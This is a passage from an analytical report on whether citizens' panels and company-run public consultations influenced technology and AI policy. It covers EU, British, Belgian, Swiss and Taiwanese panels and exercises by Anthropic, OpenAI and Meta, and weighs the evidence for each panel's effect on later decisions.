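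There is also evidence in the programme itself, whose transport section acknowledges that several research priorities came from citizens' visions. The visions probably did change the programme on a small scale, but this is much less than the organiser claimed. In the Danish Board of Technology's *Towards citizen-based research agendas*, the coordinator, Lars Klüver, said he was happy that the Commission had "listened to what European citizens find important". The article's evidence was a sentence in the programme's introduction, which said that projects like CIMULACT had enabled direct interaction with citizens. That sentence could have been true even if the Commission had not changed any calls. The project's final summary on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, likewise describes the project's "footprint" as already visible in the programme.

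Some officials also used the results to justify topics they had already chosen. This can help an official defend a worthwhile programme, but it also lets the Commission present its own plans as the citizens' wishes. It comes close to citizenwashing if the officials do not say that they chose the topics before they had the results.

### Asking at the right time

Whether the public's advice had any effect seems to have depended on whether a body with power to act was waiting for it, and whether investment had already fixed the technology's direction.

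| Case | Was a body with power waiting? | Had investment fixed the direction? | Evidence of influence on a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1987 and 1989 | Yes, parliament | Not yet | Suggestive: parliament acted soon afterwards, but no independent study traces the cause |
| Britain, 2003 | Yes, the government | Largely: companies had crops ready to sell | Weak: the decision followed the farm trials, with possible influence on the conditions |
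| United States, 2008 | No | Only in part: research money was flowing, but few products existed | None |
| European Union, 2015–18 | In part: the Commission paid, but few of the officials who replied were paying attention | In part: officials had already drafted many topics | Good, but for only a few topics |

Denmark met both conditions and is the case most likely to have had a large effect, though its evidence has been examined least thoroughly. The American forum considered a question that was still open, but it had no one to report to. Four cases are too few to establish a rule. The best-documented effect, an official in Brussels merging three topics into one, was also the smallest.

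The second condition is half of what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, society can still change its course cheaply but does not know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have built factories, workers have learned skills and customers have formed habits, so change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought that the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The commission could still have changed the course of motoring, but it could not have foreseen traffic jams or car-dependent suburbs.

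The American panellists were in the commission's position. They could discuss brain chips while nobody's business depended on selling them, but they had to rely on invented scenes to know what to worry about. In Britain, people knew more about GM crops and would soon learn more from the field trials, but companies had already spent years developing the seeds. The public still had some power because the companies needed farmers to plant the seeds and shops to sell the harvest. Investment makes change expensive, but developers can lose their investment if customers refuse the product.

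Collingridge's dilemma does not explain CIMULACT's difficulties. The citizens were consulted very early by his measure, since much of the research they proposed had not begun. But they delivered their topics only ten months before the Commission published the programme, when officials had already drafted much of it. Officials interviewed by the evaluators recommended delivering topics more than a year before publication. An exercise can come early in a technology's development and still be too late for the decision it is meant to inform. The Danish panel of 1987 was early in the technology's development and also in time for parliament's decision on research funding.

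Both sides of Collingridge's dilemma apply to advanced AI. Developers have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars to it, which makes it hard to change course, and nobody knows what the models of two years from now will do. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. Denmark's refusal to fund gene technology in animals was such a decision, because parliament could reverse it in the next research programme. A panel asked to permanently approve or ban a technology would need knowledge that nobody has. It can more reasonably advise on what to permit for the next two years, what evidence should reopen the question, and who should pay if the decision has to be undone.

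## Observed citizens' panels on AI

Since 2023, three public authorities, a university and a campaign group have each convened a panel of ordinary people to discuss AI or a closely related technology.

| Panel | Convener | Members and time | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Citizens' Panel on Virtual Worlds, February–April 2023 | European Commission | 150 people from across the EU, three weekends | Propose principles and actions for developing virtual worlds |
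| People's Panel on AI, November 2023 | Connected by Data, a British campaign group | 12 people, during the week of the UK's AI safety summit | Follow public events beside the summit and give a verdict |
| Belgian presidency's panel on AI, February–April 2024 | Belgian foreign ministry | 60 Belgians, three weekends | Describe how AI should develop in Europe |
| Taiwan's assembly on information integrity, March 2024 | Ministry of Digital Affairs | 447 people, one afternoon online | Judge proposals for how large platforms should use AI |
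| Assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | EPFL AI Center, with the University of Geneva | 40 people, four days | Choose the main issues and write proposals |

The British panel had the least official standing. No minister had asked for its advice or promised to respond to it. Its members attended the AI Fringe, a series of public talks held the same week as the summit of ministers and company leaders at Bletchley Park, and then presented their conclusions. They wanted an international body to govern AI, a place for citizens in decisions about it, and training for people whose work it changes. The governments at the summit published their joint declaration on the first day, before the panel had finished, so the panel could influence only later decisions.

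### Two panels in Brussels

The European Commission's panel discussed virtual worlds, the computer-generated spaces that companies were then promoting as the "metaverse". Although it was not strictly a panel on AI, it belongs here because the French consultancy Missions Publiques organised both it and the Belgian panel, and the same two researchers attended every session of both.

Petit and Oleart (2026) conclude in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that the two panels built support for existing EU policies that favour large technology companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Citizenwashing means using a participatory process to make a policy look publicly supported without letting the public change it.

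The two researchers followed the full meetings, moved among as many of the small working groups as they could, and took extensive notes. They interviewed organisers and talked informally with facilitators and members. They sorted the panels' recommendations by theme and the invited experts by employer. One researcher coded the recommendations and the other checked the results. To limit bias, they questioned each other's interpretations and compared notes with other observers. In Belgium they could follow only the French-speaking groups. They describe their approach as interpretive and accept that it is partly subjective.

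The analysis starts with how the organisers framed the subject. The Commission asked which principles and actions should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", which left no obvious place for the view that Europe should not encourage them. It had been holding workshops on the technology since 2021, mainly with companies and academics. The first benefit listed in the panel's information kit was trying on clothes online, ahead of medicine and education. Experts said little about who owned the technology, how its owners made money from it, or how much energy and raw material it needed.

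The Belgian organisers asked how AI should develop further in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. They invited complaints and concerns, but they too took the development of AI for granted and stressed that Europe was "lagging behind" the United States and China. Instead of an introductory briefing, they gave members a list of books, films and television series that included *Black Mirror*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and books by Microsoft's president and the head of its AI division.

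The process then limited how members could engage with the subject. On the second day of the virtual worlds panel, members cut up magazines to make collages of utopian and dystopian virtual worlds in 2050. They knew little about the technology at that point, yet they based their recommendations on these visions. The experts answered members' questions only at the end of the first weekend, when an improvisational theatre troupe also gave comic answers to the same questions. One member asked for a definition of the metaverse during the final weekend, while the groups were finishing their recommendations.

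If a citizens' assembly does scenario work before its members have learned who controls a technology, they will probably imagine futures in which nobody in particular controls it. The organizers could easily have held the collage session a weekend later.

The choice of experts also mattered. Commission staff were the largest group of experts at the virtual worlds panel, followed by academics, then company representatives and IT consultants. A director from the carmaker Renault spoke as an expert, and the organisers showed a three-minute company film celebrating Renault's use of virtual worlds, with no critical response. The Belgian panel heard from more than 40 experts, but Petit and Oleart found no trade unions or critical digital rights groups among them. When a member asked why a session on AI in warfare had discussed Ukraine but not Israel, a moderator cut the question short, though an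 expert later acknowledged Israel's use of AI.

Members of the Belgian panel were more critical of AI in the early sessions than the organisers expected, so the organisers changed the experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion. A commissioning body can reasonably correct a one-sided programme, but according to Petit and Oleart, no expert had attacked AI outright, so the organisers were correcting the members' opinion.

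More than a quarter of the 23 recommendations on virtual worlds concerned research, innovation, development and the labour market. Only one mentioned binding legislation, and only one mentioned penalties for companies, though it gave priority to rewards. The Belgian panel expressed many worries about AI in its nine messages, but its proposals stressed European leadership, private investment, low taxes and partnerships between government and business. Petit and Oleart conclude that both panels' positions largely matched existing EU policy.

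### Was it citizenwashing?

Observation is well suited to detecting interference by organisers. An official report is unlikely to mention that a moderator interrupted an awkward question. A satisfaction survey would not reveal much either, because members cannot object to the absence of a witness they did not know they could call. Petit and Oleart's evidence on how the organisers behaved is strong.

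The evidence that this behaviour changed the members' conclusions is weaker. Nobody knows what the same 150 Europeans would have recommended after a more critical briefing. They might have wanted investment in European technology anyway, since it is a popular idea and they were advising the EU. A quarter of the 23 recommendations is about six, which leaves as many as 17 on other subjects. A panel asked for "guiding principles" can also be expected to propose fewer penalties than one asked to draft a law.

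Missions Publiques, which organised the Belgian panel, gives a different account of it. According to its *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, members took stricter positions than the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) and on the role that humans should keep in decisions made with AI. They did so even though they had been told about the law. Missions Publiques sells panels like this one and had pressed the Commission to hold one on technology, so it has an interest in showing that members thought for themselves. Still, stricter rules on deepfakes seem unlikely to favour Google or Meta.

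Petit and Oleart's notes may help reconcile the two accounts. They report that the experts in the first session were mostly positive about AI, but not about deepfakes. Members then took a hard line on deepfakes, as one would expect if the choice of experts shaped their views. But this does not explain their strictness about human control. The organisers' attempt to rebalance the last session is also mixed evidence, because it shows that a mostly positive line-up had not stopped members from being critical. Comparing the drafts from the second and third weekends might show whether the new experts softened members' views.

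Missions Publiques also confirms part of the charge, reporting in its summary that the panel called for stronger investment and better communication about AI's opportunities. The members evidently supported the general direction of EU policy, even though they were stricter than the law on two points.

The Commission could have tested the effect of framing by dividing the 150 members at random into two panels of 75. One would have answered the official question. The other would have been asked whether the EU should encourage virtual worlds and, if so, on what conditions, with trade unions and environmental groups among its experts. If both had recommended investment, the framing would have mattered less than Petit and Oleart believe, but if only the first had, their case would be much stronger. Even with careful notes, two observers at two panels with similar organisers and framing cannot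 tell which of these would have happened.

Petit and Oleart support the claim that the panels served large technology firms with other research on how heavily these companies lobbied over EU digital laws. That research is relevant but does not cover the panels themselves, so the claim needs further evidence. Some of the policies the panel members backed were also meant to make Europe less dependent on American companies. Public money for European AI might help Microsoft sell computing services, or it might pay for a rival.

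Whether a panel amounts to citizenwashing also depends on what the authority does afterwards. In July 2023 the Commission published its strategy for virtual worlds. The strategy acknowledged the panel but, in Petit and Oleart's reading, mostly kept its contribution separate and used it where it supported the Commission's own arguments, which is at least cherry-picking. Panel members attended an online feedback event, but only in February 2024, seven months after the strategy was published.

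The EU institutions had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, more than two months before the Belgian panel first met, so the panel's stricter views came too late for the main decision. The panel was supposed to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024–2029, which European leaders adopted two months after the panel ended. A foreign ministry official guaranteed that the members' work would reach politicians, but the organisers also described it as a "message to society, not just political players". Petit and Oleart give no example of a politician using the panel's nine messages to defend a policy. If no politician did, the messages cannot have given any policy much legitimacy, and "ignored" may describe the panel better than "citizenwashed".

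Petit and Oleart object to citizens' panels that are cut off from parties, unions and public argument, not to all citizens' panels, and they worry that the EU is making such isolated panels permanent. By their count, nine research projects on deliberative democracy that started between 2023 and 2025 received more than €25.83 million from a single EU funding programme. Their title goes further than their evidence, which shows that the organisers narrowed both discussions in ways that suited existing policy. Nobody has shown how much this changed the members' conclusions.

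### A Swiss comparison

The assembly in Lausanne is a rough comparison, because neither the EU nor a government ran it. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university, shared the cost with a foundation, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. Demoscan, an association specialising in citizens' assemblies, designed the meetings. Members chose five issues themselves and wrote proposals on each, some addressed to society at large and others to policymakers.

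A critic could make much the same case against this assembly. A professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the opening lecture on AI and was one of the main experts on the second day. The members later asked for lasting public funding for AI research and listed EPFL first among their examples. EPFL AI Center reports from its exit survey that members viewed AI more favourably on average by the end than at the start. Members gave the EPFL team an average of 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, but successful steering would also produce a high score.

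Other proposals do not fit that account, because an AI industry lobbyist would not have made them. The members wanted a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a right for authors to refuse the use of their work by AI. These proposals suggest that a panel can call for public investment in AI without being captured by the companies that sell it. The proposed tax contrasts sharply with the Belgian panel's interest in low taxes, but the two groups differed in nationality, task and experts, and they met 19 months apart.

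Two members of the Swiss parliament spoke to the assembly on its first day, but no authority had promised a response. The organisers say they will publicise the proposals and explore how to bring them into future debates.

### What Taiwan's fraud law took from its assembly

Taiwan has the best claim to a citizens' panel on AI that led to a law. The transcript site archive.tw has several accounts of it by Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time. In one, Tang says the assembly met in March 2024, the government consulted technology companies in April, and new laws followed in May and July, a process Tang summed up as "From broad listening to law in two months". In another, Tang says of the citizens' ideas, "We translated those ideas into law."

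Tang later said that the government had called the assembly to respond to fraudulent online advertisements, but the official record describes a different purpose. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' report, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, lists four topics: whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them, and how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to reliable information, help users and raise standards. Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024) adds that the results were meant to help establish standards for evaluating AI. The ministry had opened a centre for such evaluations three months earlier.

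*Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a deliberative poll that a university in Taiwan ran with the lab for a government ministry. The government texted 200,000 random mobile numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, fewer than 1%. The 447 participants discussed proposals written by the organisers in groups of about ten and put questions to experts. They answered the same questionnaire before and after the discussions.

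The organisers balanced the participants by age, sex and region, but not by education. They also recruited digital professionals and put them in separate groups. About 88% of those who completed both questionnaires had a college degree or more, so the results are a poor guide to what less educated Taiwanese want, even though this group is as exposed to online scams as anyone else.

Support for nearly every proposal was high from the start. After the discussions, 85.3% agreed that large platforms should bear the main responsibility for reliable information, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. At least 71% must have agreed with both, so the poll did not settle its first question. The discussions mostly made members more cautious, and support fell for 14 of the 17 statements about what platforms or the government should do. Support fell most for requiring platforms to disclose the algorithms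 they use to analyse content, dropping 27.5 percentage points to 55.6%. The ministry does not explain why, though anyone worried about company influence would want to know which arguments persuaded members.

The cabinet approved the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act on 9 May 2024, 47 days after the assembly, and the legislature passed it in July. The law covers much more than AI. Taipei Times (2024) reported prison terms of three to ten years for severe fraud, and its article *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading* describes restrictions on foreign roaming cards. Only the law's provisions on advertising platforms could plausibly have come from the assembly.

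| Duty on advertising platforms | Support in the assembly | Earlier law or plans |
|---|---|---|
| Remove fraudulent advertisements | None of the reported survey questions covered this | Platforms already had to remove investment scams within 24 hours of a police notice |
| Disclose AI-generated images of people in advertisements | 89.7% wanted platforms to make users label AI-generated content | Unclear: an early draft of the bill would show whether this came first |
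| Verify who places and pays for advertisements | No reported question, but Tang said members favoured digital signatures | Parties were already negotiating a bill on digital signatures |
| Pay fines for breaking the rules | 85.5% wanted large fines when misuse of AI harms reliable information | Platforms already faced fines for leaving investment scams online |

Chung and Chung's *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts* explains that the 24-hour rule and its NT$120,000 fine come from a securities law. In an interview on the ministry's website, Tang also described platform liability as part of Taiwan's existing law on investment scams. Shan's *Legislature passes stiffer jail, fine for deepfake fraud* reports a separate amendment that raised the penalties for fraud using computer-generated images and voices.

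The evidence on advertisers' identities comes from a single conversation. Four days after the assembly, Tang told Stanford students that assembly members favoured digital signatures for advertisements and more oversight of large platforms (Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*). This testimony is useful because Tang gave it before there was a law to take credit for. But in the same conversation, Tang said political parties were already bargaining over whether a time limit in the digital signature bill should be one, two or three years (archive.tw, *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*, 2024), so that bill cannot have started with the assembly.

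The final rules are also looser than the members reportedly wanted. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *網路廣告平臺業者驗證身分技術方式及詐欺防制計畫透明度報告格式內容* allows platforms to verify advertisers in several ways. A digital signature is one, but platforms can instead accept a copy of an identity document together with a one-time password or a matching bank account.

Taiwan's campaign against fraud was nearly two years old when the assembly met. The Ministry of Justice dates the first national strategy to July 2022 and an upgraded version to May 2023, and lists five laws that the government amended before proposing the new act. *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (Yu, 2024), a study of Taiwan's response to foreign information manipulation, describes a fundamental shift of priority towards fraud from 2022. The Ministry of Digital Affairs had its own four-year plan, *智慧防詐與數位信任應用發展計畫* (2023), eight months before the assembly.

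Legislators were also putting pressure on the ministry. They had demanded quarterly reports on its work against fraud, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *針對堵詐、阻詐成效（第一季）書面報告* (2024) reproduces their complaint that fraud cases had risen by 21%, yet the national strategy mentioned the digital ministry only ten times, compared with 127 times for the interior ministry. The minister therefore had good reason to back a tough bill on advertising platforms even without a citizens' assembly.

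Most of the law would therefore probably have passed without the assembly. The strongest case for the assembly's influence is the duty to disclose AI-generated people in advertisements, which closely resembles a labelling proposal that the organisers wrote and members supported. The Ministry of Digital Affairs connects this duty with members' views, but it writes only that the draft was "in line with public expectations", which describes agreement rather than influence.

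The assembly may also have strengthened the ministry's bargaining position with international technology companies, because the minister could show that 85% of a randomly invited group wanted large fines. When the ministry discussed the results with the companies on 17 April, they said they were open to having their language models tested at the new evaluation centre and described their tools for detecting AI-generated content. But they had already built some of these tools or were about to release them. Notes from the meeting, or a draft of the bill from before 23 March, would show whether the assembly made any difference.

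In a record on archive.tw, Tang says that scam advertisements impersonating people fell by more than 94% within 12 months after the law took effect. Digital Watch's *Taiwan targets Facebook scam ads with new penalties* reports that the digital ministry planned to penalise Meta for failing to verify advertisers on Facebook, and cites a magazine's estimate that scams cost Taiwanese victims NT$400 million a day. Both accounts could be true, since impersonation is only one kind of scam. In December 2025 the legislature increased the act's penalties, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislative Yuan passes law amendments to increase fraud penalties* (2025), so lawmakers evidently did not think the problem was solved.

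### Advanced AI was not on the agenda

The organisers of the five panels did not ask about advanced AI, how fast companies should develop it, or who should own it. Four panels dealt mainly with present or near-term uses of technology, such as online shopping, deepfakes and AI at work. The British panel had a broader brief, and its proposal for an international governing body came closest to the subject of the summit.

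The Swiss members wrote in their preamble that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". They also wanted to limit how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. But none of their proposals would slow development or set conditions for training a more capable model. On ownership, they asked only for public funding for research, including Apertus, a Swiss AI project.

In the survey that preceded the Swiss assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the 59% who were as concerned about job losses. Only 10% had high trust in technology companies to develop AI responsibly. Yet the assembly made job losses one of its five issues and left out loss of control. The members chose the issues themselves, so the organisers are not solely to blame, but people are more likely to choose a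 subject if someone has explained what could be done about it. A government can retrain workers or require labels, but few of the experts at these panels seem to have described what it could do about an AI system that nobody can control.

The official record contains almost no informed public judgement on the futures that the best-known AI scenarios describe. AI companies have asked some broader questions in their own consultations, and campaigners have proposed national and global assemblies that would go further. The five panels produced less evidence of influence than their organisers had hoped.

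| Panel | Recipient | Later decision | Evidence that the panel changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual worlds, 2023 | European Commission | Strategy on virtual worlds, July 2023 | Weak: the strategy mentions the panel, mostly in support of the Commission's own arguments |
| United Kingdom, 2023 | No official recipient | None identified | None |
| Belgium, 2024 | Belgian foreign ministry, which promised to inform politicians | EU strategic agenda, June 2024 | None: the agenda came afterwards, but nothing links it to the panel |
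| Taiwan, 2024 | Ministry of Digital Affairs | Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, July 2024 | Weak for the act as a whole, suggestive for the duty to disclose AI-generated people in advertisements |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | No authority committed to respond | None identified | None |

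## Public input organised by AI companies

A company can act on public input about its chatbot by changing the chatbot, while a government usually needs a new law to act on citizens' advice about AI. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all taken part in exercises that asked the public how chatbots should behave, and the company kept the final decision in every one.

A developer could seek public input on decisions that differ greatly in importance. It could ask how a model should answer a question about abortion, whether a shopping agent must check with its user before it pays, whether to release a model, how fast to build the next one, or what the company is for. Almost all the exercises so far have concerned questions like the first two.

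### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic trained its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. The developer writes a list of principles, called the constitution. The model drafts answers, revises them to fit the principles, and learns from the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and further training makes such answers more likely. Anthropic's staff wrote the list themselves, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

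That year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation that works on public control of technology, tried letting the public write it. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT that March, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

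The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Each person had to cast 30 votes before writing a statement, which reduced duplicates. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The organisers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, abusive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

### How opinion-mapping software finds agreement

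Polis groups people by how they vote and never analyses what the statements mean. Suppose four people vote on three statements.

| | "The AI should tell the truth" | "The AI should refuse to write anything offensive" | "The AI should never censor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Ben | Agree | Agree | Pass |
| Carla | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Dev | Agree | Disagree | Agree |

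If "agree" counts as 1, "pass" as 0 and "disagree" as −1, Ana and Ben are one unit apart, while Ana and Carla are √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, units apart. The software would put Ana and Ben in one group and Carla and Dev in the other. Everyone voted the same way on the statement about truth, so it adds no distance between any of them.

The software first uses principal components analysis to reduce each person's votes on hundreds of statements to two numbers, preserving as much of the difference between people as possible. These numbers give each person a position on a map. The software then uses k-means clustering to sort the positions into groups around shared centres. Anthropic's participants fell into two groups.

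The organisers then ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus", which is calculated by multiplying together the shares of each group that agreed with a statement. Suppose group A has 700 members and group B has 300.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI should never refuse a legal request" | 95% | 20% | 72.5% | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 |
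| "The AI should give its reasons when it refuses" | 72% | 70% | 71.4% | 0.72 × 0.70 = 0.50 |
| "The AI should be honest" | 90% | 85% | 88.5% | 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.77 |

The first statement has slightly more support overall than the second, but a far lower score, because most of group B rejects it. Only the third would have entered the public constitution, which had a cut-off score of 0.723. If support is equal across groups, a statement needs 85% in each of two groups to pass, or about 90% in each of three, and few statements that rule anything out are that popular.

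*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The score partly avoids this problem, since a majority of 72.5% loses in the first row. But it protects only minorities that are large and distinct enough to form their own group. If 50 of the 700 people in group A are blind, and all 50 reject a statement that everyone else accepts, the statement still scores 0.93.

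### Who decides what people can vote on

The organisers supplied 21 "seed statements" as examples of useful contributions, and took seven of them directly from ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference among 275 statements. This is plausible, but people also learn from early examples what kind of thing to propose.

The moderation rules probably mattered more. The organisers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because chatbots in 2023 could not report anyone. Developers soon had to decide whether AI should do so. By 2025, models could send emails on their own, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, prohibits those models from acting as whistleblowers.

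The organisers also matched the length of the public constitution to Anthropic's so that the same training method would work. They counted 95 separate ideas in the company's list and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95. They merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Nobody asked the participants which principle should take priority when two conflict, as honesty and kindness often do, so that was left to training.

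### What the public's principles changed

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. This is a much cleaner counterfactual test than researchers can apply to public policy.

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%).

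Huang and colleagues describe the models as equivalent in helpfulness and harmlessness too. But their human raters found Anthropic's version slightly more harmless than the one based on the public's principles. The gap was 22 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, and was just statistically significant. It implies that raters would prefer Anthropic's version about 53% of the time.

When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other model refused to answer. The Americans who wrote the public model's principles had asked for an impartial assistant, and on political questions it declined to give an opinion more often than the other model. As a result, its answers were slightly less similar to those of Americans, both conservative and liberal, than the other model's were.

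These results show that changing the constitution changed the model, but not that the model followed any particular principle. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated whether it did. Anthropic did not sell the experimental model, but in March 2024 the company announced that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, and credited this research.

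No second public constitution seems to have followed. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document that its staff wrote, with comments from outside experts. Its recent work on public opinion has mostly been large surveys and interviews, which record people's hopes and fears but do not involve them in drafting a text.

### OpenAI's grants and the Recursive Public

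As a first step, OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered outsiders ten grants of $100,000 each in May 2023 to experiment with democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), the grants covered only questions about a model's behaviour, such as when it may give medical advice, because the company could test the answers by comparing different versions of a model. OpenAI acknowledged that the public could also help decide other matters, including how to distribute AI's benefits. It did not intend the results to be binding, "at least for now", and said it cared more about better methods than about the answers.

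In a separate exercise that June, *AI Risk Prioritization*, the Collective Intelligence Project asked a wider question. It had 1,000 Americans rank and submit endings to a sentence about what would make AI safe for the public. Participants wanted regulation and were more concerned with good governance than with any specific risk. OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond, but not to change anything.

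Ten teams won grants, out of nearly 1,000 applicants. One team combined Chatham House, a London think tank, with the AI Objectives Institute and vTaiwan, a volunteer community known for using Polis to help shape Taiwanese laws. It first asked an international group to name its priorities for governing AI. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that 307 of the group's 389 statements (79%) had at least 70% agreement, and 171 had at least 90%.

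Much of this agreement was on statements that commit nobody to anything. For example, participants agreed by 77 votes to 3 on the need to educate people about the benefits and limitations of generative AI. The participants were also a poor sample of the world's population. The team had recruited them through newsletters, social media and professional contacts, and 52% lived in the UK, 52% worked in or around AI, and about 65% were men. Devine and colleagues wanted a range of interested communities, which is a reasonable way to collect ideas, but the levels of agreement don't measure public opinion.

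The team then put a harder question from OpenAI's list to two other groups, asking whether AI should answer differently in different countries on subjects such as women's rights. In Taiwan, 43 of 75 statements got at least 70% agreement, compared with 2 of 51 among young people from around the world. Devine and colleagues conclude that people who agree on broad questions may disagree on narrower decisions, though the groups differed as well as the questions.

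The figure for young people may also exaggerate their disagreement, because it appears to leave out statements that most of them rejected. Of those who took a side, 79% rejected the idea that chatbots should give different answers on women's rights in different countries. Yet 58% thought that chatbots in very religious countries should reflect those countries' traditions. A developer could not easily satisfy both majorities, and Polis cannot make participants choose between the two positions.

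Because the first question was open-ended, people raised subjects that OpenAI had not asked about. They agreed that governments should prevent an AI arms race, and some worried about the power of AI companies. They opposed a global AI agency but wanted a permanent international forum. At a meeting of about 40 people in Taiwan, most agreed that AI companies should not decide whether an output is biased, but they argued over who should.

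These opinions went to OpenAI but were not tied to a particular decision. vTaiwan's usual process ends with the Taiwanese parliament. Devine and colleagues called the lack of such an end point a significant departure and recommended that the next pilot concern "a single concrete decision made by industry".

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) also reports that opinions often changed, sometimes from one day to the next. Some of the ten teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI and more supportive of what models did. Setting quotas for participants' attitudes could correct this skew. One team produced guidelines that had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, even on vaccine information. OpenAI then set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models.

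### OpenAI rewrites a rule

The new team's work first affected OpenAI's rules in February 2025. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says that pilot studies with about 1,000 people directly informed some of the changes. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a fuller exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States.

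Each participant saw between 5 and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four ready-made answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and the model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time.

If the agreement figure counts pairs of answers, as OpenAI's mention of pairwise preferences suggests, a random ranking would agree half the time. OpenAI also warns that the reasoning model had already learned from data on human preferences. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that training rather than the content of the rules.

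Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model each drafted changes to the rules, and the company's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, gives the old and new wording of one adopted change. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" if it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new rule allows political content for a broad audience on the same condition, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns. The new wording appears in OpenAI's rules of October 2025.

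OpenAI did not adopt two proposals for more permissive rules. Many participants wanted political content tailored to individuals, which the company refused because of the risk of large-scale manipulation. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which the company postponed until it had better safeguards. The October rules still restricted both kinds of content.

These refusals are defensible, because the participants judged one conversation at a time. A letter that persuades one voter looks harmless, but ten million of them ordered by a campaign could be harmful. OpenAI makes this point, and adds that participants judged erotica without having to consider children's safety. But the company chose the requests and a format that left out such trade-offs. It could have described the mass campaign to participants and asked them again. It also did not check the final changes with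 them, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own wishes in the result.

A later OpenAI study used the same requests and asked participants to rate six criteria for a good answer. Participants could also write their own criteria, but nobody else saw or rated them, so one person's idea could not gain support from others, as it can on Polis.

As of 2026, public input remains one of several influences on OpenAI's rules. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), any employee can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Updates usually respond to public feedback, problems found internally, changes in company policy, or new products. OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment, but it has not given the public a vote or a veto on changes.

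### Meta and the industry-wide forum

Meta chose a method closer to a citizens' assembly. It worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which also helped run Taiwan's assembly on AI, and with the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy. Its Community Forum on Generative AI was a deliberative poll with 1,545 participants, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. Democracy Technologies reports that participants met online for two sessions, one on how chatbots should offer guidance and advice and one on how chatbots should interact with people. According to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, a recurring theme of Meta's forums is that people accept many uses of chatbots as long as they are properly informed.

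In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a similar forum for six companies on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. The companies were Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal, and did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from the United States and India took part, and that civil society groups and academics checked the briefing materials for balance.

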